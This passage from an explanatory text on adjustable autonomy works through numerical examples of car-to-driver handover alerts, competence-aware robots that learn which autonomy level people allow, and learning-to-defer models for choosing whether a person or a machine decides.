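This example uses invented numbers. The lane markings end in 15 seconds, and the car can't steer without them. Pulling over safely takes 6 seconds, which leaves 9 seconds for the handover, enough for three alerts of 3 seconds each. The driver has a 70% chance of being attentive. If she is attentive, she has an 80% chance of taking over after any alert. If she is distracted, she has a 20% chance after a chime and a 50% chance after an alarm. Each alarm carries a penalty of 1 for annoying her, and pulling over carries a penalty of 20.

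| Alerts, until the driver responds | Chance of having to pull over | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chime, chime, chime | 16% | 3.2 |
| Alarm, alarm, alarm | 4% | 2.3 |
| Chime, alarm, alarm | 7% | 1.8 |

The chime is a low-penalty test of whether the driver is paying attention. If she ignores it, the chance that she is attentive falls from 70% to 37%, and an alarm is then worth its penalty.

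Pulling over combines the advantages of a coordination change and a final A. It gives the driver more time, as a postponement does, because a parked car can wait for her indefinitely, and it needs nobody's help, just like Friday's own decision. But the car has to leave itself enough time to pull over, so it must start after nine seconds even if the driver seems about to respond.

The route planner can reduce the need for emergency handovers. If the driver is likely to be asleep in an hour, the car should avoid a route that would require her to drive then.

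According to the Greenfield Recorder (2016), the researchers tested their theoretical work in a driving simulator. A simulator can show that a policy works as intended, but only data from real drivers can establish whether a distracted driver's chance of responding to a chime is 0.2 or 0.05. With three chimes, the car in the example would pull over 16% of the time if that chance were 0.2 and 26% of the time if it were 0.05.

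### Learning how much autonomy to use

Zilberstein's group later studied systems that learn from people's responses. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) replaces the choice between H and A with several levels of autonomy, four in its main example.

| Level | What the person does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carries out the action | The person's action determines the result |
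| Verified | Approves or rejects the action in advance | The agent acts if she approves, and otherwise nothing changes |
| Supervised | Watches, and can override the agent | The agent acts unless she takes over |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | The agent acts |

At every step, the system chooses an action and a level together, aiming to reach its goal at the lowest expected cost, including the cost of human help. An autonomy profile lists the levels it may use for each action in each state. A feedback profile, written λ, gives the probability of each response from the person. For a verified action a in state s, the chance of reaching state s′ is

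Pr(s′) = λ(approve) · T(s, a, s′) + λ(reject) · [s′ = s]

T is the probability that the agent's own action leads to s′, and the last bracket is 1 if the state stays the same and 0 otherwise. The system starts with a rough estimate of λ and updates it after each response.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a closed door. Having a person open it costs 10. Asking for approval costs 2. If approval is given, the robot opens the door at a further cost of 1; otherwise, a person opens it. If the chance of approval is q, asking has an expected cost of 2 + q + 10(1 − q) = 12 − 9q, so the robot should ask if q is above about 0.22.

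If the robot estimates q as (approvals + 1) / (requests + 2), the estimate starts at 0.5 and the robot asks. After three rejections in a row, the estimate is 0.2, and the robot stops asking at doors of that kind and calls a person straight away. At doors where people always approve, the expected cost of asking falls towards 3, and the robot could reduce it further by opening them without asking.

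To find out, it has to try a level that its profile may not allow. Basich and colleagues use gated exploration, in which the system considers the levels next to its current one, favouring those with lower expected cost, but needs a person's permission before it tries a forbidden one. They recommend starting with a loose profile where failure does little harm and a strict one where it does a lot. A follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), also treats the profile as absolute, defining the best policy as the lowest-cost one that never uses a disallowed level. Friday's prohibitions were absolute too, but Friday couldn't ask its user to lift one.

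Basich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated campus with doors and road crossings. Door colours meant different things in different buildings, so the robot had to learn from people's responses which doors it was allowed to open. When it repeated a single delivery, it asked for approval on 46% of its actions in the first run. By the 25th run, it used supervised autonomy for half of them. By the 150th, it did 87.5% of its actions alone and left the other 12.5% to a person.

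The robot needed about 275 responses to find the optimal level in nearly all the states it still visited. With random deliveries across the whole campus, it needed about 375. The researchers pointed out that all these responses came from help the robot needed anyway, so the training created no extra work for people.

The learning assumes that the person responds consistently and that her responses eventually stop changing. The robot must also be able to detect the differences that matter to her. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors and can't tell the two apart. A supervisor who correctly approves only the push doors will seem to the robot to answer at random. In the example above, with equal numbers of each, the robot would ask at every door, at an average cost of 7.5. If it could tell the doors apart, it would ask only at push doors, and the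 average cost would be 6.5.

The method also keeps the 2002 assumption that people's replies are correct, although the system no longer needs to know them in advance. Basich and colleagues define a system's competence as its optimal level of autonomy given how the person actually responds, so an overcautious supervisor lowers the competence of a capable robot.

The main loss is timing. Basich and colleagues acknowledged that responses may take time and that a transfer can be a complex process, but they left both out to concentrate on competence. The formula for verified actions includes approval and rejection but not a failure to respond.

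This matters in their other test, where a car has to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The car may ask for approval before it pulls out. Once it is in the oncoming lane, the designers allow only supervised autonomy or manual driving, because it is no longer safe to stop and wait for a reply. The designers therefore handled time pressure through the autonomy profile, so the car did not have to weigh the danger of waiting against the value of an answer.

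### Learning who should decide

Learning to defer is a more general approach, in which a program learns from data whether a person or a machine should make each decision. When decisions affect later ones, the problem is an MDP whose actions are the possible decision makers:

V(s) = max over d of { −c(d) + Σₐ π_d(a | s) · [ R(s, a) + Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ] }

Here d is the person or the machine, c(d) is the cost of using d, and π_d(a | s) is the probability that d chooses action a in state s. The program can estimate the person's probabilities by counting how often she chose each action in similar situations. These counts include her mistakes, so the method does not require her decision quality as an input or assume that she is right.

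Looking ahead can change who should decide, as it did with Friday's strategies. Suppose an easy decision comes just before a hard one. The expected loss on the easy decision is 1 for the machine and 1.5 for the person. On the hard decision, the machine's expected loss is 8. The person's is 2 if she also made the easy decision, and 5 if she didn't and so hasn't followed the case. A program that considers one decision at a time will use the machine and then the person, for a total expected loss of 6. Using the person for both reduces the total to 3.5.

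Past records can mislead a program about who decides better. In the following invented record, people usually took the hard cases.

| Decision maker | Loss per easy case | Loss per hard case | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (10 easy cases, 90 hard) | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Machine (90 easy cases, 10 hard) | 2 | 9 | 2.7 |

The machine's average loss is half the person's, although the person is better at both kinds of case. A program that compares the two within each kind of case will reach the right answer, but only if the record shows which cases were hard. If the person recognised hard cases by something nobody wrote down, the program can't tell them from easy ones. A program that learns while it works can avoid the problem by trying both decision makers on similar cases, but some of those trials will be mistakes that affect real people.

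Learning can reveal patterns that a designer would miss, such as a user who answers quickly except on the afternoon before a deadline. However, it can require far more data than an office assistant collects. A designer who keeps the 2002 formulas and estimates only their parameters needs relatively little data. If replies come at a constant rate, 25 of them are enough to estimate the average reply time to within about 20%, and an error of that size changes the best time limit in the worked example by only about two minutes.

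Learning a separate value for each of the meeting MDP's 2,800 states would require far more examples than any of Friday's users could supply. A shortage of examples had also hampered the decision trees.

The equation for learning to defer also assumes that whoever receives a decision makes it immediately. If the person is better at all ten of the decisions in the earlier example, and the penalty for asking her is small, a program that uses this equation will send her all ten. To handle slow replies, a designer has to restore the 2002 MDP's wait cost and its option of taking the decision back. To avoid overloading her, the designer also has to include the number of questions waiting for her in the state.
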